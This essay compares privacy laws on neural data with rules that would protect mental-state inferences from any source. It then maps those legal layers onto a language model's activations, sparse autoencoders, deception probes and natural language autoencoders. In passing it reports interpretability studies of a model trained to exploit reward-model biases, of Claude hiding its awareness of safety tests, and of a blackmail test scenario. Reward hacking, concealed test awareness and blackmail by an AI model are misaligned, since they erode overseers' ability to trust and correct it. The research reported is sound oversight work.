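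A convincing picture may also contain little information from the brain data. If the decoder conveys only that someone was imagining an outdoor scene, an image generator can still draw a realistic beach, adding sand and parasols based on its training. Zhang and colleagues report that researchers have obtained convincing reconstructions even from randomised brain data, by generating images repeatedly and selecting among them afterwards. Someone who bought old recordings could therefore produce vivid images that were mostly invented.

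Horiuchi draws on Han and Chen, who argue from existing studies of brain-computer interfaces that successful decoding depends on the task, on calibrating the system to the individual, and on whether that person cooperates or resists. A recording of someone answering email involves no experimental task and perhaps no calibration. Better software might compensate for the lack of these conditions, which made the laboratory results possible.

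Kipp's argument is stronger for lasting facts about a person. Ienca and colleagues note that models can already make sensitive inferences about present and future brain health, including early signs of cognitive decline, without decoding any mental content. Researchers have also shown that re-identifying people from their brain measurements is feasible. Such inferences depend much less on what someone was thinking during the recording, and they stay relevant for longer. If software in 2031 finds a predisposition to dementia in a recording from 2026, an insurer would still want to know, but few people would care what the wearer had been thinking about that day.

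The best reason to protect old recordings is therefore that they may later reveal a person's health and identity. This reason holds even if mind reading never becomes possible, and it applies to genetic data too.

### The case for protecting the inference

Critics of source-based laws focus on when data acquires meaning. Magee and colleagues compare raw data to ink on paper, which conveys meaning only through its arrangement. They argue that EEG signals, heart rate variability and eye movements have no intrinsic meaning but become meaningful when software interprets them as signs of a mental state. If that meaning makes brain data sensitive, other data with the same meaning should be sensitive too.

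They apply this reasoning to Colorado, whose legislators cited the mental states and emotions that neural data can reveal. Eye-tracking data can reveal them too, but the act gives it no comparable protection. Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People’s Privacy?* reports that Ienca and Farahany also fear companies will combine neural information with other digital data to infer someone's mental health or political allegiances, and then sell those inferences.

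Magee and colleagues would replace neural data with a broader category, "cognitive biometric data", which covers neural data plus data from other biometric technologies and body sensors that someone could process to infer mental states. These states may be cognitive (such as thinking and understanding), affective (emotions) or conative (desires and intentions). Legislators would add the category to existing lists of sensitive data. The safeguards would mostly be familiar: informed consent, limits on the amount of data and its purposes, rights to see, correct and sometimes delete it, and security. The paper cites a survey of 23 jurisdictions, all of which had security requirements. Purpose limits existed in 22, 22 gave people data rights, and 17 required both notice and opt-in consent for sensitive data or something close to it.

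This proposal covers many more sensors, but its protection still depends partly on the source of the data. The paper bases its category on biometrics rather than "mental data", a term for any data from which someone could infer a mental state, because biometrics make a clearer legal standard. A person's emails and social media posts are not biometric data, so the proposed definition would not cover them, even though the paper lists social media interactions among the sources that can reveal mental states.

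On a more thorough version of the argument, the source of the data doesn't matter. Horiuchi cites Brown, who distinguishes natural, digital and neurotechnological forms of mind reading. Noticing that a friend looks worried is natural mind reading. Digital mind reading uses data such as phone activity and online behaviour, and neurotechnological mind reading uses brain measurements. Brown opposes limiting protection to the neurotechnological kind. The intrusion seems much the same whether a company discovers that someone is depressed by using an EEG headset or a phone. In a study by Balliu and colleagues that Horiuchi discusses, passively collected smartphone data helped to predict how the severity of participants' depression would change.

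*Brain Data in Context* (2024) makes the political argument that stressing what is distinctive about brain privacy, rather than what it shares with other privacy problems, could weaken efforts to pass stronger general privacy laws. A legislature that has just passed a popular law on brain headsets may feel less pressure to deal with data brokers. This is hard to test, and the opposite is also possible, because an unusual and sympathetic case can attract votes that a general privacy bill would not. KFF Health News reports that the neural-data bills in California, Colorado and Montana passed unanimously or nearly so.

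Some companies might prefer a source-neutral rule for commercial reasons. In *Beyond neural data*, an article with the same main title as the academic paper, Pintarelli and Oxley (2025) call for protecting people from inferences across technologies. Oxley runs Synchron, which develops brain implants, and a rule that applied equally to phones and implants would not put implant makers at a disadvantage. This possible commercial benefit does not make the argument wrong.

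### UNESCO's Recommendation

UNESCO has gone further than most legislatures towards protecting inferences. Its General Conference adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology on 12 November 2025. The Recommendation is not legally binding, but Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* suggests that it could become a starting point for binding laws or support enforcement under existing ones.

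According to Horiuchi, paragraph 17 of the UNESCO text calls for the same ethical principles to govern neurotechnology and any data from which someone could infer a mental state, whether that data is neural, indirect neural or non-neural. UNESCO gives eye tracking, heart rate variability and skin conductance as examples of indirect neural and non-neural data. By the same account, paragraph 83 recommends tiered regulation based on risk, so the same principles need not produce the same duties in every case.

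Paragraphs 85 and 86 ask countries to consider treating all these kinds of data as sensitive personal data when the data can be used to infer mental states. They also address commercial practices, including making access to goods or services depend on handing over the data, sharing it without a proper legal basis or explicit opt-in, and using it for targeted advertising without free, prior and informed consent.

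The Recommendation does not set a test for when data "enables" such an inference, and almost any personal writing enables some inference about the writer's mood. A country that followed paragraph 85 literally might treat every complaint to customer service as sensitive. Horiuchi's scheme is meant to provide a narrower test.

### One applicant, scored in two ways

Horiuchi illustrates the problem with two hypothetical cases. In both, an employer receives a score that classifies a job applicant as emotionally unstable. In the first case, software computed the score from neural signals that a wearable device recorded. In the second, it used the applicant's writing and earlier online posts. Everything else is the same, including the score's format and accuracy, how long the employer keeps it and the hiring decision it informs.

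A source-based law may protect the applicant when the score comes from a headset but not when it comes from their writing. This difference is hard to justify from the applicant's point of view, because both scores are used to infer the same thing about their mind, are equally likely to be wrong, and could keep them from getting the job.

European law already draws a similar distinction. The EU's AI Act prohibits systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban covers inferences from biometric data but not from written text. An employer who used an AI system to infer anger from a worker's face could therefore be breaking the law, but one who used it to infer anger from the worker's emails would not be breaking this rule. The guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could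 read the ban more broadly.

Horiuchi proposes a common trigger with three conditions:

1. Technology produces or materially shapes a representation, such as a score, label, ranking, profile or vector (a list of numbers).
2. Someone presents the representation, or treats it in practice, as evidence of how a person thinks, feels, attends, remembers, intends or decides, or of their psychological disposition.
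3. The representation is linked to an identifiable person, or someone could reasonably link it to one.

Both of the applicant's scores meet all three conditions. The provider cannot avoid the trigger by calling a score "engagement" or "risk", because the second condition depends on how people use the score. The trigger excludes, for example, a spelling assistant that predicts the next word and a manager's unaided impression that an applicant seemed nervous.

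Once the trigger applies, duties can arise at three stages, which Horiuchi calls regulatory objects. The first is input and elicitation, which covers the data and how someone obtained it, including the questions they asked and how they calibrated the system. At this stage, companies would have to give notice, get permission and avoid tricking people into revealing themselves. The second is the attribution, meaning the score or other claim about the person's mind, which the person could see, correct and contest. The third is use, where duties fall on whoever acts on the attribution, in this case the employer. Duties accumulate from one stage to the next, and later compliance cannot repair an earlier failure. For example, an applicant's consent to the use of a score would not excuse a company that had obtained the underlying data covertly.

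The strength of the duties depends on seven yes-or-no questions about matters such as secrecy, pressure and the importance of the decision. Both versions of the applicant's case reach the highest of three tiers because the score affects a job. The employer would have to validate the score specifically for hiring, tell the applicant what part it played, and have it reviewed by a person with authority to disregard it. Where feasible, the employer would also have to offer an equivalent way to apply without mental-state inference.

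The neural source still matters in this scheme, but only through features that make a practice riskier. Horiuchi tests this with three variants of the headset case. If the device is invasive, the company has extra duties concerning bodily safety and removal. If the device is closely integrated with the applicant's body, the company has to ensure that it keeps working and that the applicant can stop using it safely. If the device can respond to the signals by intervening, for instance with stimulation, it needs an emergency stop. The employer has no extra duties merely because an ordinary headset measures the brain.

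The classification assumes that the employer is open about the score and that the applicant can reasonably refuse. If either assumption fails, the practice can become presumptively prohibited, provided that the score concerns a "core attribute" such as mental health. Emotional instability would plausibly count. An applicant will almost certainly notice a headset, but an employer can easily score old posts without telling anyone. The writing version is therefore more likely to be secret, and so more likely to be prohibited, yet a source-based law protects applicants less against it.

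### How each rule treats the middle layer

Some processed data, such as band powers, falls between raw voltages and mental inferences and has no mental label. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) offers another way to deal with this data in its working definition of neurodata, which it wrote because the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, does not mention neurodata. The definition covers "first order data gathered directly from a person's neural systems" and second-order inferences from that data.

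The first part covers more than raw recordings. The ICO's *Defining neurodata and neurotechnology* gives the example of a headband that gathers raw information on brain patterns, which an algorithm uses to indicate how alert the wearer is. The ICO classifies the alertness reading as first-order data. Second-order inferences are broader conclusions, such as a prediction of the wearer's future performance, and may draw on other information as well as the reading. In *Regulatory issues*, the ICO also accepts that neurodata can include estimates of emotional states and of engagement at work.

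An attention score from EEG is clearly neurodata under this definition, while its status is uncertain under most of the American laws. But the classification could mislead people into thinking the score is a measurement. An alertness reading, like Emotiv's attention score, is an inference, and it can be wrong even when the voltages are recorded accurately. An employee disputing such a reading is in a weaker position if the regulator groups it with measurements.

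Horiuchi classifies processed data by how it is used rather than where it came from. A physiological measurement with no mental attribution does not trigger duties, so band powers that are stored but unused don't either. A vector triggers them if someone uses it as evidence of a person's mental state, even if it is unlabelled and nobody can interpret it. For example, a company might convert an applicant's EEG into 70 band powers and feed them into software that rates emotional stability. It would have duties over the input as soon as it set up the system for this purpose, before the software had rated anyone.

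The table compares how the proposals and the UK definition apply to the applicant.

| Information about the applicant | UNESCO's Recommendation | Magee and colleagues | ICO | Horiuchi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG voltages | Covered | Covered | Covered | Only if the system is set up to infer a mental state |
| Band powers with no mental label | Covered | Covered | Covered | Only if the system is set up to infer a mental state |
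| Instability score from EEG | Covered | Unclear | Covered | Covered |
| Instability score from writing | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

The entry is unclear because Magee and colleagues define their category as data that people could use to infer mental states, which describes the evidence better than the inference drawn from it. They probably intend to protect the inference as well, since they note that the right to correct data is more meaningful for a faulty inference about someone than for raw biometric readings. Legislators who adopt the proposal would do well to include inferences explicitly in the definition.

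Functional sorting also has a gap. Suppose the software predicts directly from the band powers whether an applicant will resign within a year, without inferring emotional stability. Horiuchi's trigger does not apply to a variable merely because it correlates with a mental characteristic. If nobody treats the prediction as evidence about the applicant's mind, the employer could use the applicant's brain data to reject them without triggering any of the scheme's duties. A source-based rule would cover this case because the band powers came from measuring the brain.

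The UK has not yet decided how much protection neurodata should have. In the ICO's view, whether neurodata counts as special category data, which gets additional safeguards, will in many cases depend on the purpose of the processing and not on the technology. According to Lewis Silkin, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows ministers to add new kinds of data to the special categories, and the ICO is preparing formal guidance. Adding neurodata would be a source-based reform. The ICO's definition of neurodata excludes anything inferred through other biometric technologies, so the applicant would gain nothing from the reform if the employer used eye tracking or old posts.

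### Switching the input, and the problem of typing

The most obvious objection to a source-based rule is that companies can avoid it by changing the input. An employer who finds the rules for headsets too strict could buy a score based on writing instead. Horiuchi presents this as a possibility and does not claim that employers have done it. Defenders of source-based laws can reply that the writing-based score is still subject to some regulation. California, for example, gives people some rights over inferences in a company's profile of them, whatever the source. The employer would avoid only the additional duties that come with sensitive data.

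That reply makes the problem smaller but does not explain why the additional duties should depend on the input. One explanation is that a headset collects more information than the score needs, while computing a score from a few posts does not. This justifies stricter rules for storing the recording, but not for the score once the recording is gone.

Legislators could try to prevent avoidance by defining neural data more broadly. But Victory points out that typing involves signals that travel from the brain through the peripheral nerves to the hands, so a broad enough definition would make all data about typing sensitive. Exclusions like California's and Montana's prevent this, but a company can then infer someone's emotional state from their heart rate, breathing, perspiration and speech. Victory regards this as functionally no different from using data collected directly from the nervous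 system, and potentially more revealing.

Magee and colleagues expect a similar complaint that cognitive biometrics is too broad a category. They reply that laws on biometric identification face comparable ambiguities, and that regulators can issue guidance on data that does not clearly support mental inferences. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because it is much harder to check whether eye movements revealed boredom than whether a face-recognition system identified the right person. Regulators would therefore have less evidence to base their guidance on.

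### Treating a guess as a fact

A different objection to inference-based rules is that regulating a weak product could give it credibility. If the law creates a category of "mental data" and puts an instability score in it, employers and courts may come to believe that the score really contains part of the applicant's mind. Horiuchi avoids the term "mental data" for this reason.

The available evidence gives good grounds for caution. In a study by Peters and Matz that Horiuchi describes, two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, estimated people's personality traits from up to 200 of their archived Facebook posts. The average correlation between the models' estimates and people's own questionnaire answers was 0.29. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that one measure accounts for in the other:

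0.29² ≈ 0.084

The estimates therefore accounted for about 8% of the variation in people's answers. Even for the trait with the highest correlation, 0.33, the figure was about 11%. These were older models, and newer ones may do better. But a hiring manager who saw only the label "emotionally unstable" would not know how unreliable it was.

Under Horiuchi's proposal, the law would cover a claim about someone's mind because the claim can affect them, whether or not it is true. Covering a score would not make it valid or admissible as evidence. The applicant could demand to know how the software arrived at "unstable" without conceding that it had detected anything real. Companies would also have to keep what Horiuchi calls interactional provenance, a record of the task, the calibration and the intended context. A reviewer could then see, for instance, that a company had calibrated the system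 in a clinic and never tested it on job applicants.

This is a good answer as legal doctrine, but it may not change how people behave. If a form calls a score a "regulated mental-state attribution", a busy manager could take the score seriously no matter how carefully the statute disclaims its accuracy. Source-based rules largely avoid this risk because they protect voltages without implying that the voltages mean anything. But they also single out the nervous system, which Victory warns encourages exaggerated beliefs about what neurotechnology can do.

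Better accuracy would not solve the problem either. It would make people less likely to lose a job over a wrong score, but an accurate score can still expose a secret or show an advertiser when a person is vulnerable. Horiuchi therefore separates duties concerning validity from duties concerning intrusion. A company that proved its depression detector was right 99% of the time would have met its validity duties, but its intrusion duties would have become more important.

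### Regulating only the use

If harm comes mainly from how people use a score, perhaps the law should restrict those uses rather than the recording or the inference. Horiuchi calls this the most serious alternative to the source-neutral trigger.

The ICO commissioned a citizens' jury of 20 members of the UK public, which met for three online sessions in March 2026. According to Nesta's *A citizens’ jury exploring public views on neurotechnology and neurodata*, many jurors were comfortable with devices that track fatigue and attention to prevent accidents at work, but many opposed using neurodata to track employees' focus. Both uses could involve the same headset and even the same attention score, but the first protects workers while the second helps employers judge them. The source of the data and the content of the inference therefore can't explain why jurors viewed the two uses differently.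 Yet many of the same jurors also supported a new legal category for brain data, because they thought such data captures things that people cannot control. Twenty people cannot represent a country, but their answers suggest that people who have time to think about the issue may want rules about both the data and its use.

Horiuchi agrees that a direct ban is best where legislators can define the harmful act and identify who is responsible for it. But scores circulate, which is a reason for people to also have rights over the attribution itself, before anyone uses it. A wellness company might generate an instability score that an employer buys two years later. If the law applied only to the hiring decision, the applicant would have had no chance to correct the score in the meantime, and the employer might be unable to discover how the company had produced it.

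The same reasoning about timing counts against Horiuchi's own trigger when applied to recordings. Suppose a meditation company goes bankrupt and sells five years of customers' EEG recordings to a data broker that has no plans for them. The scheme would impose no duties yet, because no one has made a claim about anybody's mind and a general technical capability to make one is not enough. If an insurer later bought the files and began searching them for signs of cognitive decline, its duties would start at that point, when the customers might not know that their recordings still existed. A source-based law that required consent for sales would apply when the meditation company sold the files, but it would not protect someone whom the insurer assessed from their emails.

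## Which parts of a language model match which legal layer

No neural-data law applies to a language model's own internal states. California's law, for example, protects consumers, whom the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1223* (2024) defines as natural persons who live in the state. Comparing a model with the legal layers is therefore only an analogy. In the simplest version, saved activations correspond to raw recordings, extracted features to processed signals, and readable interpretations to mental-state inferences.

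Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, likens activations to neural activity in the brain in its announcement *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) and describes them as encoding Claude's "thoughts". Šekrst and Geld (2026) reply in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this is debated and that the technical paper behind the announcement is more careful.

Suppose a company uses a language model to manage its servers, and an employee types, "We need space. Last week's backups can go." The model has 60 layers, and each activation contains 8,000 numbers. Software saves the activation that layer 40 computes at the end of the message. The model then replies, "Before I delete anything, is there another copy?"

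### Activations and recordings

An EEG headset measures the brain from outside and misses most of its activity. Most other methods are also indirect. For example, *SB 1223* (2024), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes scanners that use radioactive tracers to follow the brain's chemical signals.

A model's activations are part of its computation. For example, layer 41 takes the 8,000 numbers from layer 40 as its input, so changing them can change the reply, whereas changing a number in an EEG file does not affect the person who was recorded. Activations in a running model therefore correspond to brain activity, which exists whether or not anyone records it. Only a saved copy of the activations resembles a recording, and that copy can be exact, unlike an EEG file.

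It is harder to say when a recording exists for a language model than for a brain. A headset has to record voltages before it can compute a score, even if it deletes them a moment later. A monitoring tool for a language model can run inside the same program, read the activation from memory and save only the result. A rule about stored recordings would then not apply. A right like Vermont's, which protects people from unauthorised access to their brain activity, would still have an equivalent, because the tool accesses the activation even if it doesn't save it.

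The copy is also a better starting point for interpretation than anything available for a brain. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, recalls a thought experiment by the philosopher David Lewis in which an interpreter knows every physical fact about a man and has to work out what he believes and wants. Nobody will soon know that much about a person, but researchers can know nearly all the computational facts about an AI system. A single saved activation is a small part of those facts, since it comes from one layer at one point in the text, but a developer who has kept the model and the input can recompute the rest.

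### Features and processed signals

The closest equivalent to the software that computes band powers is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train separately from the language model. Barez and colleagues describe it as an encoder followed by a decoder:

z = σ(W_in h + b_in)

ĥ = W_out z

Here h is the activation. The encoder multiplies h by W_in, a table of learned numbers, and adds an offset, b_in. It then applies σ, which in a common version replaces negative results with zero. The result, z, has one value for each feature in the dictionary. If the dictionary has eight times as many features as the activation has numbers, z has 64,000 values, almost all of them zero.

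The decoder rebuilds the activation from those values. Each feature has its own list of 8,000 numbers, d, which forms one column of W_out, and the decoder adds up these lists in the proportions given by z. With invented values for the message about backups, the sum might begin:

ĥ = 5.2 d₂₀₅₅₁ + 3.9 d₄₈₃₁₀ + 2.4 d₁₂₀₄ + …

Training adjusts both steps to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average, over a large collection of activations:

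‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The reconstruction term, ‖h − ĥ‖², is the sum of the squared differences between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The sparsity term is the sum of the sizes of the values in z, multiplied by λ, a constant that researchers choose. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but usually makes the reconstruction worse.

Training penalises the sum of the values in z instead of the number of active features because that number stays the same when a value changes slightly, so it can't be used to work out which way to adjust the value. With a penalty on the sum, the network could shrink every value in z and enlarge the lists in W_out to compensate, so researchers usually fix the length of each list at one. The penalty also tends to make values too low even when a feature is clearly present. Some newer versions avoid this by keeping only the k largest values, with k often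 between 32 and 150.

None of this names the features. As Šekrst and Geld point out, features that nobody could understand would satisfy the training objective equally well. A person or, often, another language model labels each feature afterwards by collecting the inputs that produce its highest values and looking for what they have in common. Researchers can then test a label by how well it predicts the feature's values on further text. The three features above might be labelled "deleting files", "backups" and "tests and evaluations".

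Until a feature is given a mental label, its values are like band powers. Many features never get a usable label. Chalmers describes a sparse autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet that had 34 million features, with around 100 active at a time. Just under half seemed interpretable.

The match is weaker in other respects. Engineers can write down the formula for alpha power before recording anyone, and the band is the same for every wearer. A feature dictionary is learned from many inputs, and different inputs can produce a different dictionary. This dependence on inputs affected an experiment in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). The experiment used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit known biases in the software that scored its answers.

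In earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, automated auditors could discover this motive using a sparse autoencoder trained on the same documents as the model. The auditors failed when the autoencoder's training text left out the documents describing the biases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their autoencoder on generic text, and their auditors found features for particular habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

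A feature value therefore describes an activation in terms learned from other activations, just as a person's attention score depends on a model trained on other people. A feature value is still more like a processed signal than an inference, because "feature 20,551: 5.2" doesn't describe what the model is doing, though a company could argue that relying on other activations already makes it an inference. The distinction gives little protection, because anyone with the list of labels can quickly look up feature 20,551.

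Features also preserve more information than band powers do. Nobody can recover voltages from band powers, but a sparse autoencoder is trained to lose as little information as possible, and anyone with z and W_out can rebuild an approximation of h. A company that deleted its recordings and kept the processed signals would therefore lose much less information with a language model than with a headset.

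### Probes start with the label

A linear probe goes straight from the activation to a label. To build one for deception, researchers collect activations from answers they know to be honest and from answers they know to be deceptive. They then choose a list of numbers, w, and an offset, b, so that the formula below gives results near 1 for the deceptive answers and near 0 for the honest ones:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

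The expression w·h means multiplying each number in the activation by the corresponding number in w and adding the results. For the message about backups, p might be 0.08, which a monitoring tool could display as "deception: 8%".

The developer never has a processed signal without a mental label, because researchers chose the label before they trained the probe. Emotiv developed its attention score similarly, by putting people into a state it had already named and recording their EEG. A law limited to recordings and processed signals would cover the saved activations behind the 8% but might not cover the 8% itself.

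A probe does almost the same arithmetic as a sparse autoencoder, which also computes a weighted sum of the activation for each feature. Suppose feature 1,204 had exactly the same weights as a probe for "the model is being tested". Whenever the feature was active, its value would rise and fall with the probe's score. Only the probe's score would be a claim about the model, though, because the feature's value has no label. The only difference between a processed signal and an inference can therefore be the meaning people have attached to the number. Horiuchi's proposal for human data allows for this, because the duties it imposes depend on whether someone treats a number as evidence about a mind.

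Many probes are trained with labels that do not concern mental states in the ordinary sense. Chalmers discusses a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to play the board game Othello. They used probes to identify, from the network's activations, which squares held black or white tiles. When researchers altered an activation so that a black tile read as white, the network's moves became more appropriate to a white tile, which suggests that it was using this information. The researchers could train these probes because they knew where the tiles were, but it is much harder to find answers that everyone agrees are deceptive.

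### Descriptions in ordinary language

A natural language autoencoder has the same basic design as a sparse autoencoder, but text takes the place of the numbered features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build theirs from copies of the model they want to study:

1. The original model processes some text, and software takes an activation, h, from one layer. In their main evaluations this layer was two-thirds of the way through the model.
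2. A second copy, the verbalizer, gets a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector. Software rescales h and inserts it where the numbers for a placeholder word would normally go. The verbalizer then writes four or five short pieces of text.
3. A third copy, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one that produced h. It processes the text without seeing h, and a learned transformation converts its final activation into an estimate, ĥ.
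4. Software measures the squared distance between h and ĥ, and uses it to train both the verbalizer and the reconstructor.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to bring ĥ closer to h. The verbalizer affects the error only through the words it outputs, so it needs reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that receive a high reward. The basic reward is −‖h − ĥ‖², so the reward is higher when the description lets the reconstructor bring ĥ closer to h.

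Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

fraction explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

The symbol h̄ stands for the average activation. A reconstructor that ignores the text and always returns the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. If always returning the average gave an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error was 0.15, the score would be 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

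This objective does not require the text to make sense, and in some early runs the text became garbled even as the score rose. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation, which typically produced scores of 0.3 to 0.4. During later training, they penalized the verbalizer for moving too far from its starting style.

Garbled text of this kind would count as a processed signal that happened to consist of letters, because it encodes the activation without making any claim. A readable description makes claims, but it also still works as a code. When the researchers paraphrased descriptions or translated them into French, the reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. The reconstructor can turn a few paragraphs of English into a fair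 approximation of an activation. (That does not make the English true, since a description can be good enough to identify an activation and still be wrong about what it does.)

For the message about backups, the verbalizer might produce text such as "The assistant suspects this request is a test and intends to ask before deleting the backups." This closely resembles a mental-state inference, but much of real verbalizers' output does not. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied one to a rhyming couplet, the output described the poem's form and suggested possible continuations.

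Other descriptions are about the user. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. When one replied in Russian, the descriptions suggested that it was representing the user as a native Russian speaker. A model's activations contain information about whoever wrote the text as well as about the model, whereas a headset recording is mainly about its wearer.

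A developer that ran a natural language autoencoder on customers' chats and stored conclusions about each customer could already have duties to those customers under California's rules on inferences in consumer profiles. Those duties would not depend on whether the model has any privacy interest of its own.

### Topics, beliefs and goals

The labels on features and the sentence about the assistant's suspicion are both readable interpretations, but they make different kinds of claims. Chalmers distinguishes between interpreting a system's concepts and interpreting its propositional attitudes. Concepts include "backup" and "Golden Gate Bridge". A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "the backups are gone". A propositional attitude is a way of relating to a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true, intending to bring it about or supposing it for the sake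 of argument.

Knowing which concepts are active in a system is not enough to determine which proposition it represents. Chalmers notes that "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether a system was representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Likewise, the features "deleting files" and "backups" could both be active whether a model was preparing to delete last week's backups or to refuse.

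We can know which proposition a model represents without knowing the model's attitude toward it. The model could represent "the backups are gone" as a goal, as something that has already happened, or as a possibility it considers while working out what might go wrong. Similarly, the feature for "tests and evaluations" might be active because the wording resembles an exam question, even if the model does not represent itself as being tested.

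An active feature for a topic is therefore not enough to count as a belief or a goal. Its label is more informative than a band power because it names something in ordinary language, but less informative than a statement about what someone thinks or intends. The nearest human equivalent might be a report that a person is paying attention to backups, which is still a mental-state inference, but a much weaker one than the claim that the person intends to delete them.

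Chalmers allows for exceptions, since some features may correspond to whole propositions, such as that a piece of code is unsafe, or to attitudes such as uncertainty. Other features may track tendencies. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet had a feature labelled "sycophancy" that was active when the model was being sycophantic. But people can flatter without thinking about flattery, so the feature doesn't necessarily mean that the model was representing the concept.

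Researchers have made some progress in combining concepts into propositions. Feng and colleagues trained probes that detect names and countries, and another that matches each name to its country. From a description of a small artificial world, their method can extract statements such as "Greg lives in Italy". Chalmers's long-term goal is thought logging, which means keeping a running record of a system's important attitudes, such as "Goal: I win this game of chess". A list of active features could support such a record but is not itself a record of attitudes.

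Even an ideal record might need facts from outside the model. Many philosophers hold that what a belief is about depends partly on the believer's surroundings. The model could have the same activation whether the backups are real or invented by a tester, so the saved file alone may not show whether the model's "belief" is about real backups.

Such an interpretation does not assume that the model has a mind. Chalmers proposes using "generalized" propositional attitudes, which even a thermostat can have, since it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. "The assistant intends to ask" could be true in this thin sense without implying that the assistant has any experiences or interests. The question of whether a mind is present hardly arises in human privacy law, because everyone accepts that the person wearing the headset has one.

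### Output, written reasoning and weights

The closest human equivalent of a model's reply is behaviour, which California and Montana treat as an effect of neural activity and not as neural data. MoFo (2025), a Morrison Foerster client note on Montana's law, gives the example of someone who wears an EEG headset during a memory test. The electrical signals count as neurotechnology data, but the person's sweating does not. A model's reply is more like the sweating, because it results from activations but does not contain them.

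Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Chalmers calls this text "pre-interpreted" because it already consists of sentences and may state goals or probabilities. It resembles a person thinking aloud, and a law modelled on California's would treat conclusions drawn from it as inferences from nonneural information. The match is imperfect because each word of the reasoning becomes part of the input for the words that follow, so the text is part of the computation as well as a product of it. The same is true of the notes someone makes while doing long division on paper, which help produce the answer but would not normally be called neural data.

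A model's written reasoning can leave out or misstate what affected its answer, which is one reason developers also examine activations. Anthropic tested whether Claude takes destructive actions while writing code. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions of Claude's activations showed signs 16% of the time that Claude was representing the situation as a test, although Claude never said so. If those descriptions are right, a privacy rule that covered activations but not output would protect information that the output does not contain.

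Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found the opposite in a different test, which gave the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer. There, signs of test awareness appeared more often in the written text than in the descriptions. They had sampled only 50 of the thousands of tokens in each response, so they could easily have missed the relevant passage.

A model's weights, the numbers set during training and fixed while the model runs, are the hardest part to match to a legal layer. Chalmers distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment from standing ones, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. In a neural network, active attitudes would be encoded in the activations and standing ones in the weights. American neural-data laws mostly cover measurements of activity. Weights are not activity, and the developer has them from training the model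 rather than from measuring it.

Brain anatomy is a closer comparison for the weights. Ienca and colleagues define brain data to include the brain's structure as well as its activity, so their definition would cover a purely anatomical scan. But such a scan does not capture the strength of every connection between neurons, while a file of weights contains the whole network. The same weights may serve thousands of conversations at once, so they cannot show what the model was representing when it replied to the employee.

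### One activation under three definitions

Applying these definitions to the backups means replacing "nervous system" with "network" and ignoring the requirement that the data be about a person. California's definition depends on measurement, while Montana's *SB 163* (2025) adds "data associated with neural activity".

UNESCO's Recommendation also covers non-neural data that someone can use to infer mental states. A brochure by UNESCO's Canadian, German and British national commissions says neural data reveals the structure, activity and function of the nervous system.

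The table gives the most likely result for each item and, like the earlier table of state laws, leaves out conditions about a company's purpose.

| Item | California | Montana | UNESCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved activation: 8,000 numbers | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Feature values: 5.2, 3.9, 2.4 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Statement that "deleting files", "backups" and "tests and evaluations" are active | Unclear | Covered | Covered |
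| Probe score: "deception: 8%" | Unclear | Covered | Covered |
| Verbalizer's sentence: "suspects this request is a test…" | Unclear, with a stronger case for coverage | Covered | Covered |
| The model's reply | Excluded | Excluded | Covered if someone can use it to infer a mental state |
| Conclusion from the reply that the model is cautious | Excluded | Unclear | Covered |
| Weights | Probably not covered | Unclear | Probably covered |

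A company would have a weak case in California for arguing that copying an activation is not measuring it. The Assembly committee's analysis counts even indirect measurements as neural information, and an exact copy records activity more faithfully than any indirect measurement does.

California's privacy act defines an inference as the derivation of information, data or conclusions from another source, which is broad enough to include calculating the feature values z from the activation h. But the act's definition of neural data excludes only inferences from nonneural information. The feature values are inferred from the activation itself, so they stay covered.

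The dictionary's list of labels existed before the employee typed anything, so it is not information about this activation. It becomes relevant once someone reports which labels were active. That report, like the probe score, is similar to an attention score from EEG because it depends on a measurement but goes beyond what was measured.

California's act more plausibly covers the verbalizer's sentence than an attention score. The act protects personal information that "reveals" neural data. An attention score hardly does this, but the reconstructor can recover much of the activation from the verbalizer's full description. A company could answer that the reconstructor would recover less from one sentence out of five, and that even the full description doesn't reveal the activation to someone who lacks the reconstructor. A court would have to decide whether information can "reveal" something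 that only special software can extract from it.

Montana's wording avoids most of these difficulties, because the features, the probe score and the sentence are all associated with the network's activity. The law's definition of neurotechnology also extends to devices that alter the nervous system's responses, and a natural language autoencoder can do the equivalent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description to mention a mouse instead of a rabbit, used the reconstructor to turn the change into numbers, and added those numbers to an activation. The model changed its rhyme as intended in about half of the attempts. Whether Montana's wording covers the weights is less certain. They are not activity, but they help determine every activation, so on a literal reading they are "associated" with activity.

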